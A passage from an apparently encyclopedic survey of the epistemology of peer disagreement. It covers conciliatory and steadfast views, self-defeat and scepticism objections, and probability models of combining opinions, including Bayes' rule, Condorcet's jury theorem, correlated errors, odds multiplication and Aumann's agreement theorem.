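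Others deny that conciliation depends on uniqueness. Justin's reason is that peers, as he defines them, are equally likely to be accurate. Both copy-editors may have been perfectly rational, but 76 and 70 cannot both be correct. He proposes a weaker uniqueness thesis, that a given body of evidence allows at most one maximally accurate credence. This formula is unhelpful, because the most accurate credence in a true claim is 1 whatever the evidence, but the thought behind it is sound. Suppose the evidence at a trial permits both the belief that the accused is guilty and the belief that he is innocent. If I then learn that my belief is permissible, I have learned very little about whether it is true, since the opposite belief is permissible too. To keep my belief unchanged, I would need some reason to think that my way of weighing the evidence leads to the truth more often than yours, and if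 you are my peer I have none. So when the evidence permits several responses, we may both be rational without either of us having a reason not to move. Kelly's example seems to show otherwise mainly because moving from 0.7 to 0.69 is hardly worth arguing about, unlike a gap between 0.8 and 0.2.

Palmira tries to account for both the restaurant case and the philosophers' case by giving a different view of what the parties ought to do. He argues that when they discover their disagreement, they should reopen the question by going over the evidence again, checking their reasoning and, if necessary, looking for more evidence. He thinks they can't do that while keeping their old beliefs or moving to new credences, because either would mean treating the question as settled. While the question is open, they may suspend judgement or adopt an attitude he calls hypothesis, which means leaning towards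 one answer while still inquiring.

His argument against new credences is doubtful. A doctor who is 60% confident of a diagnosis hasn't settled the question in any sense that would make another test pointless. But his proposal fits Rudy and Ruth quite well. Each can go on developing a theory and defending it in print as a hypothesis, without being confident that it is true.

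## Arguments from consequences: self-defeat and scepticism

Philosophers like Rudy and Ruth also disagree about how to respond to disagreement. Able, well-informed people reject the conciliatory view, and its defenders mostly regard them as peers. The view therefore seems to require its defenders to lose much of their confidence in it. It also seems to require the rest of us to lose confidence in most of what we believe about philosophy, religion and politics. Critics reject the view because of one or both of these consequences.

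### A rule that applies to itself

Christensen (2013), in *Epistemic Modesty Defended*, illustrates the first problem with the example of two philosophers. After thinking hard about disagreement, Connie has a credence of 0.99 in the conciliatory view. Steadman is equally confident of a steadfast view. They go through each other's arguments thoroughly and neither is persuaded. Connie thinks Steadman is as likely as she is to be right about philosophy, and she has no independent reason to make an exception for this topic. So she lowers her credence to about 0.5, as her view requires even if her original reading of the arguments was correct.

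This doesn't yet show that the conciliatory view is false. Misleading evidence often makes it unreasonable to believe something true, and if every epistemologist came to accept the view, Connie could be confident of it again. Critics need to show that she is in a worse position than someone with misleading evidence.

One argument is that Connie can never settle on a credence, but the philosopher Matt Weiner pointed out that there is a stable one. At 0.5, she thinks there is an even chance that the steadfast rule is correct, in which case she should have ignored Steadman and stayed at 0.99. If she averages what the two rules recommend, weighting each by her credence in it, she moves up to about 0.75. But now she is more confident of the conciliatory rule, so she should give its recommendation more weight, which brings her down to about 0.62, and so on. The stable credence is the one that this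 averaging leaves unchanged. If Connie starts from complete certainty, her final credence *c* must satisfy *c* = 0.5*c* + 1(1 − *c*), so *c* is 2/3.

Christensen finds the reasoning odd even if it settles on a stable level of confidence. The more probable Connie thinks the conciliatory view is, the more she lowers her confidence in it. Likewise, thinking the steadfast view more probable makes her more confident that it is false. He attributes this to the averaging rule, because the conciliatory view by itself requires only the first reduction.

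Elga (2010), in *How to disagree about how to disagree*, makes the more serious charge that the conciliatory view gives incoherent advice. Suppose Connie also has an opinion on some unrelated philosophical question. The arguments alone would put her confidence at 0.9, and her peers' dissent should lower it to 0.52. But she has become less sure of the conciliatory view, so she now gives dissent less weight, and it seems she should move back up a little. Any figure except 0.52 violates the conciliatory view, so following the rule apparently requires her to break it. This problem would remain even if everyone accepted the view, because a correct rule shouldn't give contradictory advice in any possible situation.

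The argument depends on the step from "Connie doubts the rule" to "Connie should stop following the rule exactly". Some replies try to prevent the doubt, and others deny that the second claim follows from the first.

### Exempting the rule, or following it in doubt

Elga tries to prevent the doubt by recommending that people move towards their peers' views on many subjects, but not on disagreement itself. This looks like special pleading, and he defends it with an analogy. He imagines that *Consumer Reports*, a magazine that rates products, has rated itself the best consumer magazine for twenty-eight years in a row. A reader complains that it is rigorous about toasters and makes an exception for itself. But if the magazine recommended trusting a rival instead, and the rival rated a different toaster highest, its readers would have two incompatible pieces of advice. Elga thinks that any basic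 rule for forming beliefs must likewise favour itself over its rivals.

Blessenohl, in *Self-Exempting Conciliationism is Arbitrary*, rejects both this defence and the philosopher John Pittard's argument that the reasons for deferring to peers apply only to ordinary disagreements. Christensen (2026), in *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, explains why the exemption is uncomfortable. Philosophers reach their views about rationality by much the same kind of thinking as their other views, so someone who is modest about every other disputed question but certain of her theory of disagreement must explain how she found the truth about rationality when so many experts missed it.

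Christensen also doubts that consistency requires the exemption. Elga's argument draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that a reasonable method for forming beliefs must yield the estimate that it is at least as accurate as its rivals. But you could expect your method to be accurate without being confident that a particular theory of rationality is true. This difference is easy to miss in the magazine analogy, because people who buy a consumer magazine want only accurate ratings.

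Matheson (2015), in *Epistemic Norms and Self-Defeat*, proposes a more modest repair, which weakens the conciliatory rule without exempting it from itself. On the revised view, other evidence can defeat the doubt that a peer's dissent creates, even if this evidence gives no reason to distrust the peer. The view then no longer requires people both to believe and not to believe the same thing, since what they should believe depends on all their evidence. This may restore consistency, but it doesn't give Connie any evidence that would defeat her doubt, so she may still have to doubt the view.

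Christensen accepts the doubt. His example is Modini, a philosophy student who is inclined to be modest about her abilities. She feels 0.95 confident of one answer to Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about rational choice. She then learns that slightly over 70% of decision theorists agree with her and over 20% favour the other answer, and she drops to 0.75. Later she meets senior students who are more likely than she is to be right about rationality. They tell her that a rational person relies on her own judgement and ignores evidence that she is fallible, and she comes to think they are probably right. But she goes on forming her beliefs modestly, because she expects that ignoring her fallibility would make them less accurate, and she would "rather be right than rational".

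Modini shows epistemic akrasia, because she thinks that what she believes is probably irrational for her to believe. This makes the reply awkward for conciliatory philosophers who used the oddity of akrasia to argue that Rory, the pilot flying to Hawaii, should lose confidence when she hears about the oxygen. The cases differ, since Rory has reason to think that her original confidence is inaccurate. But Christensen now argues that a defence of akrasia based on what the person expects to be accurate cannot succeed in general. He holds that akrasia can be rational anyway, so anyone who agrees with him needs some other reason for Rory to heed the warning. One such reason is that evidence that her calculation may be wrong also gives her reason to doubt its result, whatever she thinks about rationality.

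In 2009 Christensen suggested that conciliatory philosophers could work hard to spread arguments for their view without being confident of it, and hope that everyone would eventually agree. By 2013 he thought this underestimated the difficulty, because hoping for future agreement does not answer Elga's charge of inconsistency. He said in an interview with 3:16 that he is less confident of conciliationism than he would be if all excellent epistemologists endorsed it, but suspects he is still a bit more confident than conciliationism allows.

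Will Fleisher makes the earlier suggestion more precise by distinguishing belief from endorsement, a commitment to a theory for the purposes of inquiry. Someone who endorses a theory develops it, defends it against objections and tries out its consequences. She can reasonably do this without believing the theory, if it is promising. This explains how Connie can write papers in favour of the conciliatory view while her credence in it is 0.5. It is less clear that endorsing the view helps her decide how confident to be of rain tomorrow, since a theory worth investigating may still be a poor guide to everyday judgements. Bryan Frances has suggested that people could use the conciliatory view as a rule of thumb without believing it, which comes closer to giving her that guidance.

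### Dixon's argument that there is no hope

Dixon argues in *No Hope for Conciliationism* that such repairs will almost certainly fail. Justin reports his basic argument as follows. Peers who recognise that they disagree about a claim should suspend belief in it. Peers recognise that they disagree about conciliationism, so they should suspend belief in it too. Dixon then extends the argument to every attempt to rescue the view. A conciliatory philosopher ought not to believe a premise that peers dispute, so an adequate defence would need undisputed premises, but peers dispute nearly everything in this debate.

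Justin replies that the self-defeat objection succeeds only if disagreement always requires suspending judgement, and that peers can adjust their credences instead. Suppose eight philosophers have a credence of 0.9 in some version of the conciliatory view, two have a credence of 0.1, and all are peers. If all ten adopt the average, 0.74, they can still be fairly confident in the view despite their disagreement.

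This shows that Dixon's conclusion doesn't follow in every case, but it helps conciliatory philosophers only a little. If the ten were evenly divided, with five at 0.9 and five at 0.1, the average would be 0.5. Justin claims only that a favourable distribution is possible, not that it is actual. A favourable distribution also doesn't answer Elga's objection, which concerns possible situations as well as actual ones.

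The self-defeat argument shows that defenders of the conciliatory view shouldn't now be very confident of it. But it proves the view false only if people must stop following a rule when they come to doubt it. That is a substantial assumption, and Modini's case gives some reason to reject it. She would hardly improve her beliefs by ignoring her own fallibility just because some senior students had convinced her that rational people do so.

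### How much would we have to give up?

Even if the conciliatory view is consistent, it may be very demanding. *Disagreement: What's the Problem?* (King 2012) presents a sceptical argument, defended by Richard Feldman and Hilary Kornblith, that runs roughly as follows: You should suspend judgement when you disagree with someone you acknowledge as a peer. You often disagree with such people about things that matter a great deal to you. So you should often suspend judgement about those things, at least until you have more evidence.

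Philosophy is an obvious place to apply this. Christensen cites David Bourget's analysis of a 2020 survey that asked philosophers 100 questions. Two philosophers picked at random are likely to disagree on about half of them. Philosophers' opinions also don't fall into a few large schools, so a philosopher can't suppose that she was lucky enough to join the school that gets most things right. If her strong opinions are nearly all correct, she must be extraordinarily lucky or talented, and it would be immodest to assume that she is. Christensen adds that philosophers dispute practically every interesting theory once they consider it, so someone who has just thought of a new theory should doubt it even before anybody has objected.

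Machuca (2024), in *Disagreement*, accepts the sceptical conclusion and favours suspension in ethics and religion as well. He points out that each of us takes part in countless disputes. We could usually be right in them only if we were remarkably reliable on a wide range of subjects and surrounded by people who aren't. We also disagree with ourselves. A teacher may grade the same work differently depending on the time of day, and a judge may give a harsher sentence after his basketball team has lost. Such influences could also affect our disagreements with other people, and we often can't detect them. Machuca therefore doubts that self-trust or private information about our own condition can often give us good reason to favour our own side.

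He also revives an argument from Sextus Empiricus. When two people disagree, each can ask the other for a reason, and then for a reason for that reason. The answers must go on for ever, return to something already in dispute, or stop at an assumption. None of these seems to settle the matter. But the same argument applies to beliefs that nobody disputes, such as the belief that there is a bill on the table, so it supports a much broader scepticism. Someone can think that disagreement is a good reason for doubt without accepting that every belief needs a further reason.

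The conciliatory view also requires suspension less often than the slogan "suspend judgement when peers disagree" implies. Modini still favours her answer to Newcomb's problem, because most experts do. A student who began confident of the minority answer would have to change sides rather than suspend. Suspension is the natural result when peers are evenly divided and nothing else favours one side. Many disputes in philosophy, religion and politics may be like this, but one has to show it separately for each question.

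### A shortage of peers

King accepts for the sake of argument that disagreement with an acknowledged peer requires suspending judgement, but denies that we meet such people often. He uses the strict definition, on which peers share all their evidence and assess it equally well, and adds that they must have good reason to think they do. He describes two metaphysicians, Mike and Keith, who had similar training and have discussed their disagreement at conferences and by letter. They know many of the same arguments but not all, so their evidence differs. He then imagines two philosophers who read the same books, go to the same conferences and keep logs to make sure they spend equal time on the question, which hardly anybody does. Even their evidence differs if intuitions count as evidence, because one finds it intuitive that free will requires indeterminism and the other doesn't.

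The natural response is to relax the definition of a peer, as Kelly does. King replies that this would make the first premise false. If the detectives Holmes and Mason share all their evidence except one clue, they are peers by a relaxed standard. But if Holmes alone has the clue that proves the defendant guilty, he needn't suspend judgement when Mason disagrees.

This reply is weaker if peers are people who are equally likely to be right about the question. Holmes and Mason aren't peers in that sense, because the clue makes Holmes more likely to be right. And two people can be peers without having the same evidence or methods. Cocchiaro and Trpin (2025), in *The puzzle of scientific disagreement*, give the example of primatologists at two leading institutes, in Germany and Japan, that gather and interpret evidence very differently. The two groups could still be equally likely to be right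 about how great apes communicate by gesture.

King says the most straightforward way to find out whether someone is as likely to be right as we are is to compare track records, which are often hard to come by. In philosophy, it is hard even to say what a track record would be, since there is no agreed list of correct answers. So his best point may be that we seldom know who our peers are.

But not knowing whether someone is your peer doesn't obviously help you keep your belief. King himself suggests a better principle for the sceptic, that it isn't rational to keep your belief if you know that someone disagrees with you and have no reason to think that you are more likely to be right. Suppose that whenever two people disagree, exactly one is right, and that one of them is right in 80% of those cases, but neither has any idea which of them it is. Each should think that her own chance of being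 right is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5, the same as if they knew that they were equals. Cocchiaro and Trpin add that if two people aren't peers, presumably at least one of them is facing a superior and ought to defer.

King leaves open how often people lack any reason to think they are better placed, and whether such a reason must be independent of the dispute. A doctor arguing with a patient about a drug usually has a good independent reason. Two voters arguing about a tax may each have such a reason on some points, such as experience of running a business or living on benefits, but no idea how to compare them. People can therefore be unsure who is better placed even when they know they aren't equals, so the rarity of peers weakens the sceptical argument much less than it first appears to.

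### Suspending judgement and carrying on

If disagreement does call for suspending judgement, it matters what that requires of a person. On Friedman's account, suspending judgement on a question means having it open. She has also held that people who are inquiring into a question have suspended judgement on it, and that people who have suspended judgement are inquiring at least in a minimal sense. This would fit Machuca's description of the followers of Sextus, who suspend judgement very widely while continuing to look for the truth.

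Both halves of the claim are open to objection. A traveller who believes that she locked her front door may go back to check it, so inquiry doesn't seem to require suspension. Friedman could say that by going back she shows that she no longer takes the answer for granted, but this makes it hard to double-check anything one believes. Suspension doesn't seem to require inquiry either. In McGrath's example, an employer stops wondering about an employee until more evidence arrives, and in Wagner's, a physicist gives up on a question for good, yet both seem to have suspended judgement. If these critics are right, a person who suspends judgement about God because of disagreement may keep reading about the question or stop. Which she should do depends partly on whether more reading is likely to help.

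The prospect of further evidence is also central to Cocchiaro and Trpin's account of scientific disagreement. They discuss a public dispute early in the COVID-19 pandemic between Johan Giesecke, who advised Sweden's public health agency, and Neil Ferguson, who led a response team at Imperial College London. The two disagreed about what proportion of infected people would die and whether severe restrictions would greatly affect the number of deaths in the long run. They had roughly the same data, mainly from China and Italy, and neither gave way.

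Cocchiaro and Trpin first argue that the two men did have reason to conciliate. The data may have permitted more than one reasonable interpretation, but they couldn't both be accurate. Ferguson said that most epidemiologists agreed with him, but much of the relevant work was still awaiting peer review in April 2020. He may also have been counting colleagues who shared his background, so their agreement may not have been independent.

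Cocchiaro and Trpin also find a reason to hold firm, because a scientific community benefits when its members pursue different theories. If everyone gives way early, the community may settle on a mistake before anyone has tested the alternatives. Kevin Zollman's computer models suggest that some scientists' stubbornness can prevent this. Cocchiaro and Trpin conclude that neither consideration cancels the other. Holding firm is more often appropriate when researchers expect new evidence, while conciliation is usually appropriate when two people get different answers by using the same method on the same facts. Urgency and the scientists' values complicate the choice, and Cocchiaro and Trpin say that Giesecke and Ferguson may well have been rational to hold firm.

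Their argument for holding firm supports continuing research better than it supports continuing to believe. The community benefits because Ferguson develops one model and Giesecke tests another approach, and both could do that work with less confidence in the outcome. Fleisher's distinction is most useful here, because it allows a scientist to suspend belief in a hypothesis and still endorse it. She can design experiments that would support the hypothesis if it were true, answer objections that might otherwise lead people to abandon it too early, and, like Rudy and Ruth, defend it in print.

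Separating what scientists believe from what they work on may be harder in practice. In Zollman's models, each scientist works on whichever theory she currently thinks is better, so if the scientists all come to agree, they all do the same research. Real scientists may behave similarly, because it is hard to spend ten years on an idea that seems as likely to be wrong as right. A funding body could reduce the problem by paying for rival projects, whatever their leaders believe.

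But endorsement isn't enough when a scientist advises a government. Ministers deciding whether to close schools need to know how likely a forecast is to be right, and they can't judge that just from knowing that the model is promising. Ferguson could have kept defending his model among epidemiologists while telling ministers that an equally qualified colleague had reached a different conclusion, and that this made him less confident.

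## Probability models: what two or many opinions are worth

Ministers who hear that two equally qualified epidemiologists disagree should become less confident in either forecast. They can use probability theory to calculate exactly how much less if they know how reliable the two people are and how much they tend to make the same mistakes. In larger groups, the tendency to share mistakes often matters more than each member's reliability.

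### Two opposed verdicts

Suppose two radiologists are looking for a fracture on a scan. Each is right 90% of the time, both when there is a fracture and when there isn't. Their errors are conditionally independent, meaning that, given the true answer, a mistake by one doesn't change the chance of a mistake by the other. The first says there is a fracture and the second says there isn't. If there is a fracture, the chance of this pair of verdicts is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. If there isn't, the chance is 0.1 × 0.9, which is also 0.09.

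The doctor who ordered the scan can apply Bayes' rule to these figures. The rule is simplest in terms of odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.8 corresponds to odds of 4. The doctor multiplies her earlier odds by the likelihood ratio, which is the chance of getting this evidence if the claim is true divided by the chance of getting it if the claim is false. Here the ratio is 0.09/0.09 = 1, so the two verdicts cancel and her confidence returns to what it was before she heard either. That is 0.5 if half of all such patients have a fracture, and 0.8 if 80% of them do. The verdicts would also cancel if both radiologists were right 60% of the time, or if both were right 99% of the time.

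So treating two peers equally doesn't always mean ending up at 0.5. The doctor can use her 80% because it comes from records of earlier patients, and neither verdict already reflects it. Her case therefore need not support Kelly's view that the original evidence still counts after the opinions have balanced. Someone who is party to the dispute has to be more careful. *A Vindication of the Equal-Weight View* (2009) quotes Elga's explanation that "prior" here means prior to thinking the claim through and finding out what the other person thinks. The diner's high confidence in $43 comes from doing the sum, so it is already one of the two verdicts and she can't count it again as her prior.

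Describing a witness as "right 80% of the time" can mislead. Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016), in *Updating on the Credences of Others*, note that a witness's reliability could mean the chance that she reports a claim if it is true, or the chance that the claim is true if she reports it. If 80% of patients have a fracture, a radiologist who says "fracture" every time without looking at the scan is right 80% of the time, but his verdict is no evidence of a fracture. To apply Bayes' rule, we need to know how often he says "fracture" when there is one and how often he says it when there isn't.

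Unlike the scan, the restaurant bill has many possible answers. Suppose each diner is right 90% of the time, and mistakes are spread evenly over ten wrong figures. If all eleven figures were equally likely beforehand, and one diner says $43 and the other $45, each of those figures has a probability of about 0.48, and the probability that both diners are wrong is about 0.05. If both had said $43, the probability that they were right would be about 0.999. For two equally reliable people who agree on a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers, it is only 0.988. Agreement on the bill is stronger evidence because two people who both go wrong will seldom arrive at the same wrong figure. This advantage disappears if everyone who goes wrong makes the same mistake, such as forgetting the tip, and the probability is then 0.988 again.

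### Majorities and margins

Suppose five people vote on a yes-or-no question, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. Each voter is right 70% of the time, again with conditionally independent errors. Four vote yes and one votes no. Each yes vote multiplies the odds of yes by 0.7/0.3 and each no vote divides them by the same amount, so the no vote cancels one of the four yes votes. The odds are then (0.7/0.3)³, or about 12.7, which gives a probability of 0.93 that the answer is yes. A three-to-two vote for yes would give a probability of 0.7, the same as a single yes vote.

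Condorcet's jury theorem (1785) concerns the chance, before anyone votes, that a group's majority will be right. If an odd number of voters are equally reliable, are each more likely than not to be right, and make conditionally independent errors, that chance rises with the number of voters and approaches 1. When each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority is right 78% of the time with three voters, 84% with five, 92% with eleven and over 99.99% with 101. If each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters lowers the majority's chance of being right. When each voter is right 40% of the time, for example, a majority of five is right only 32% of the time.

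The 0.84 for five voters is an average over close and lopsided votes, so someone who knows the actual split can estimate more accurately how likely the majority is to be right. That estimate depends on the margin. Easwaran and colleagues point out that if each juror is right 80% of the time, a unanimous vote by ten jurors is exactly as strong evidence as a vote of 1,010 to 1,000. Both give odds of more than a million to one that the majority is right. Easwaran and colleagues say the two votes are equally strong if the jurors are independent, although many people would find the unanimous vote more convincing.

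That reaction is reasonable. Among 2,010 independent jurors who are each right 80% of the time, about 1,608 should vote for the right answer, give or take a few dozen. A vote of 1,010 to 1,000 is practically impossible on those assumptions. Anyone who saw such a vote should conclude that the jurors were less reliable or less independent than she had thought, and should not be nearly certain that the majority is right.

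### Opinions with a common source

If the four people who voted yes had all copied their answer from one source, their votes would together count as one. The single dissenting vote would balance it, so the probability that yes is correct would be 0.5 instead of 0.93.

An onlooker often doesn't know whether people have copied, and strong agreement can itself be a reason to suspect a shared source. Suppose she starts out thinking there is an even chance that these four copied. After the vote, her probability that they are right should be 0.57. This is below 0.71, the approximate midpoint between 0.5 (the value if they copied) and 0.93 (the value if they voted independently), because the vote also raises the probability that they copied from 0.5 to about 0.84. People who copy from one source always agree, while four independent voters of this kind agree only about a quarter of the time.

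Philosophers disagree about whether an opinion that depends on someone else's can add anything. Kelly gives no extra weight to a student's belief if the student holds it only because her teacher does. Jennifer Lackey objects that people who depend on others are often not so passive. They can accept a claim on someone's word while considering whether that person is reliable and looking out for signs of error, and then their agreement should count for something.

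The probability model supports her. Suppose one of the four voters is a teacher who is right 70% of the time, and the other three are students who have heard his answer. If each student repeats a right answer 95% of the time but a wrong one only 60% of the time, each student's agreement multiplies the odds that the answer is right by about 1.6. If one independent voter who is as reliable as the teacher disagrees with all four, the probability that the four are right is 0.80. If the students would repeat anything the teacher told them, their agreement doesn't change the odds, and the probability is 0.5 again.

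The philosopher Zach Barnett asks instead whether one should have expected the agreement. If you could have predicted with certainty that two thinkers would reach the same conclusion, he argues, their shared belief is no better evidence than the belief of one of them alone. This covers Field's case of two people who have never met but are bound to respond to the evidence in the same way. When agreement is merely likely, its value depends on why it was likely. Two independent accountants who are each right 99% of the time will agree on about 98% of yes-or-no questions. Yet if yes and no were equally likely beforehand, the second accountant's agreement raises the probability that the first is right from 0.99 to 0.9999. It would raise it much less if the two were likely to agree because they had learned the same faulty rule.

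People with equally good records may also tend to go wrong on the same questions. Suppose again that you and Rory, the copy-editors in Justin's example, are each right on 85% of articles, and that you are both right on 80% and both wrong on 10%. If your errors were independent, you would both be wrong on only about 2%. On the supposed figures, learning that Rory agrees with you raises the chance that you are right from 85% to 89%. On a yes-or-no question with independent errors, it would rise to 97%.

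For numerical estimates, there is a simple formula for how much correlation reduces the value of a group. Suppose *n* people estimate the weight of a suitcase from the same photograph. Their errors have the same variance *σ*² (a measure of how widely they spread), and every pair of errors has a correlation of *ρ*, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always move exactly together. The average of all the estimates then has a variance of *σ*²(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)/*n*. The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of *σ*²/*m*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of sources:

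*m* = *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

Ten estimates with a correlation of 0.5 are worth 10/5.5, or about 1.8 independent ones. Adding more people can never raise this above 1/*ρ* = 2. Part of each person's error comes from the photograph, which misleads everyone in the same way, and part from their own judgement. Averaging more estimates gradually removes the second part but leaves the first.

This formula concerns the variance of an average. It doesn't give the probability that a majority is right, so 1.8 can't replace the number of votes in the voting calculation. It also doesn't account for constant bias. If people always underestimate the weight of suitcases by five kilos, the average of their estimates will also be five kilos too low.

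Under majority voting, correlated errors can make a large group less accurate than one of its members. Suppose each voter has a 90% chance of being right on 60% of questions, but only a 40% chance on the rest, which are misleading. Each voter is then right 70% of the time overall. But the majority of a very large group will almost always be right on the ordinary questions and wrong on the misleading ones, so it is right only about 60% of the time. The jury theorem fails here even though the voters err independently on each question. An onlooker can't tell which questions are misleading, so learning that one voter got a question wrong would give her reason to expect that others did too.

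Much the same is true of repeated samples from a language model. If the model usually gets a particular sum wrong in the same way, drawing more samples will only show more clearly which answer it gives most often. Another model's most common answer may be different, but one has to measure how correlated the models' errors are.

### Averaging and multiplying

People can also report their credences instead of voting yes or no. Bayes' rule covers this case in principle, but to apply it you would need to know how likely each person was to report each possible credence, both if the claim is true and if it is false. With two claims, two peers and credences in steps of 0.1, Easwaran and colleagues count over 300,000 basic possibilities. Nobody has a view in advance about what a professor she has only just met will think, either. So Easwaran and colleagues look for a simpler rule.

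The usual simple rule is to average the two credences. Easwaran and colleagues propose multiplying the odds instead, a rule they call Upco, short for "updating on the credences of others". Under Upco, two people with credences of *p* and *q* should both move to *pq*/(*pq* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *q*)). Suppose both spectators at the horse race have a credence of 0.8 that Horse A won. Each has odds of 4 to 1, which multiply to 16 to 1, a credence of about 0.94. Averaging would leave them at 0.8, as though neither had learned anything from the other's agreement.

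| The two credences | Average | Multiplied odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| 0.97 and 0.96 | 0.965 | 0.999 |
| 0.4 and 0.9 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| 0.5 and 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| 0.2 and 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The second pair comes from an example of Christensen's. A doctor is 0.97 confident that a dose is right, after allowing for the chance of a mistake, and an equally qualified colleague independently reaches 0.96. It would be odd for the first doctor to become less confident because her colleague agrees with her slightly less strongly. Christensen thinks her confidence should rise, and that this is compatible with giving her colleague's opinion equal weight.

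Averaging and multiplying give the same result when two credences add up to 1, as with 0.2 and 0.8. Easwaran and colleagues suspect that philosophers came to identify equal weight with averaging because they mostly discussed cases like this. On their account, equal weight requires only that the result not depend on whose credence is whose, and multiplying meets that condition. Multiplying also gives the same result in any order. Someone with a credence of 0.3 who meets peers at 0.5 and 0.8 ends up at 0.63 whichever she meets first. If she averages after each meeting, she ends up at 0.6 if she meets the peer at 0.5 first, and at 0.525 if she meets the peer at 0.8 first.

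But multiplying is right only on fairly strict assumptions. A peer must be, for example, four times as likely to report 0.8 if the claim is true as if it is false. The credences must rest on independent evidence, and 0.5 must be the neutral starting point. Suppose two doctors both know that 80% of patients have a fracture and know nothing else about their patient. Both have a credence of 0.8, and neither has information the other lacks, but multiplying their odds gives 0.94. Dividing by the odds they share corrects this, giving 4 × 4/4 = 4, which is a credence of 0.8.

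The connection with evidence is clearest when people have opinions about an objective chance, such as how often a bent coin lands heads. *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024) builds on the philosopher Franz Dietrich's result that, in such cases, multiplying your probabilities by another person's in effect adds their evidence to yours. Suppose we both start with no idea of the coin's bias. I see seven heads in ten tosses, and you see two heads in ten different tosses. If we multiply our probabilities for each possible bias and rescale them, we get what either of us would have believed after seeing all twenty tosses, nine of them heads. If we had watched the same ten tosses, multiplying would count each toss twice.

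Easwaran and colleagues give an example of the same danger. One person has a credence of 0.8 and two others have 0.6. If she multiplies the odds for all three, she reaches 0.9. But if the other two have already combined their opinions and moved to 0.69, and she treats these as independent, she reaches 0.95. Justin's ten philosophers are a more extreme case. Eight have a credence of 0.9 in a conciliatory view and two have 0.1, so their average is 0.74. Multiplying their odds gives more than 500,000 to one in favour, which is absurd for people who have mostly read the same papers.

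So the right rule depends on whether the credences rest on the same evidence. Multiplying suits spectators who saw the race from different places. Averaging is usually safer for people like Ana and Ben, who study the same weather data. If both arrive at 0.8, Ben's agreement can reassure Ana that she read the data correctly, but it can't make the data any stronger.

### Averages that create connections

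A less obvious problem with averaging is that it can make two claims evidence for each other when neither person thought they were. Suppose Carla gives each of two new firms a 0.2 chance of surviving the year, Dev gives each a 0.8 chance, and both treat the firms' fates as independent. Carla's credence that both will survive is then 0.04, and Dev's is 0.64. If they average all their credences, they give each firm 0.5 but give 0.34 to both surviving, whereas independence would require 0.25. Learning that one firm had survived would now raise their credence in the other's survival from 0.5 to 0.34/0.5 = 0.68.

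The order of events also matters. If the news about the first firm had come before they compared probabilities, Carla would still have given the second firm 0.2 and Dev 0.8, and they would have averaged to 0.5. Under Bayes' rule, the order in which people receive the same evidence never affects the result.

Jehle and Fitelson (2009), in *What Is the "Equal Weight View"?*, give an example in which averaging reverses a judgement that two people share. Both think that learning one claim should lower their credence in another, from 0.40 to 0.33 for one person and from 0.70 to 0.69 for the other. After they average, learning the first claim raises their credence in the second from 0.55 to 0.59. Jehle and Fitelson show that peers can avoid such results by splitting the difference only approximately, but in this example at least one credence has to be more than 1/16 away from the midpoint. Peers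 also sometimes have to choose between reaching exactly the same credence and moving equally far.

These results count against averaging as a general rule, but the connection it creates between the two firms isn't always a mistake. Suppose an onlooker thinks there is a 50% chance that Carla has judged both firms correctly and a 50% chance that Dev has. The onlooker's credence that both firms will survive should then be 0.34. If the first firm survives, that is evidence for Dev, who should then get four times as much weight as Carla, so the onlooker's credence that the second firm will survive should be 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. It would be a mistake to keep giving Carla and Dev equal weight after learning that the first firm had survived. But if being right about one firm has nothing to do with being right about the other, the averaged credence of 0.34 is too high. Multiplying the odds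 of the four possible combinations gives 0.25, which preserves the independence on which Carla and Dev agreed.

McCutcheon (2019), in *What the "Equal Weight View" is*, takes a similarly mixed view. He cites a proof by Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera that someone who defers to a peer's credences as she does to her own, and always splits the difference, risks having credences that are incoherent over time. But he also says that Bayesian updating comes close to splitting the difference in special cases, and he criticises Jehle and Fitelson's argument against it.

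### Why perfect reasoners cannot agree to disagree

After people exchange credences once, they often still have more to learn from each other. In 1976 the game theorist Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same prior probabilities, and their current credences in a claim are common knowledge, those credences must be equal. Something is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.

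Lederman's *People with Common Priors Can Agree to Disagree* sets out the full assumptions. The two people begin with the same probabilities for every possible state of the world. In Aumann's original model, each person's information sorts the states into groups, and she knows which group contains the actual state but can't tell the states within it apart. She updates by conditionalisation, which means ruling out the states that conflict with her information and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. Both people have common knowledge of all this and of each other's credences.

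In the proof, Ana has a credence of *p* in the claim, Ben has a credence of *q*, and both numbers are common knowledge. The smallest set of states that they commonly know to contain the actual one is made up of whole groups of Ana's, and also of whole groups of Ben's. Ana's credence must be *p* in each of her groups in this set, because otherwise it would not be common knowledge. The claim therefore has a probability of *p* in the set as a whole. By the same reasoning about Ben's groups, its probability in the set is *q*. They started with the same prior, which gives the claim only one probability in that set, so *p* = *q*.

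A small example shows how people can reach this point by talking. Someone rolls a fair die and it shows 1. The claim is that it shows 1 or 4. Ana learns only whether the number is from 1 to 3 or from 4 to 6, and Ben learns only whether it is from 1 to 4 or is 5 or 6. Each knows what kind of information the other has. Ana's credence is 1/3 and Ben's is 1/2. Ana announces 1/3, but Ben learns nothing from this, because she would have said the same if the number had been from 4 to 6. Ben announces 1/2, and Ana stays at 1/3. An observer might think she is just being stubborn when she repeats it, but Ben can now rule out 4, because Ana would have worked out a 4 from his announcement and moved to 1. He therefore moves to 1/3 too.

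Aaronson, in *The Complexity of Agreement*, asks whether such conversations would take impossibly long. He shows that two people with a common prior can probably come within *ε* of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/*ε*² bits, however much each of them knows. He also describes how these conversations would differ from ordinary ones. Suppose Bob says there is a 5% chance that useful quantum computers will exist by 2050, and Alice replies that she puts it at 90%. Before she hears Bob's new estimate, Alice should expect it to be 90% on average, whereas few people expect an opponent to come round so completely. Even perfect agreement can be inaccurate, and Aaronson's analysis deliberately ignores whether the estimates match reality.

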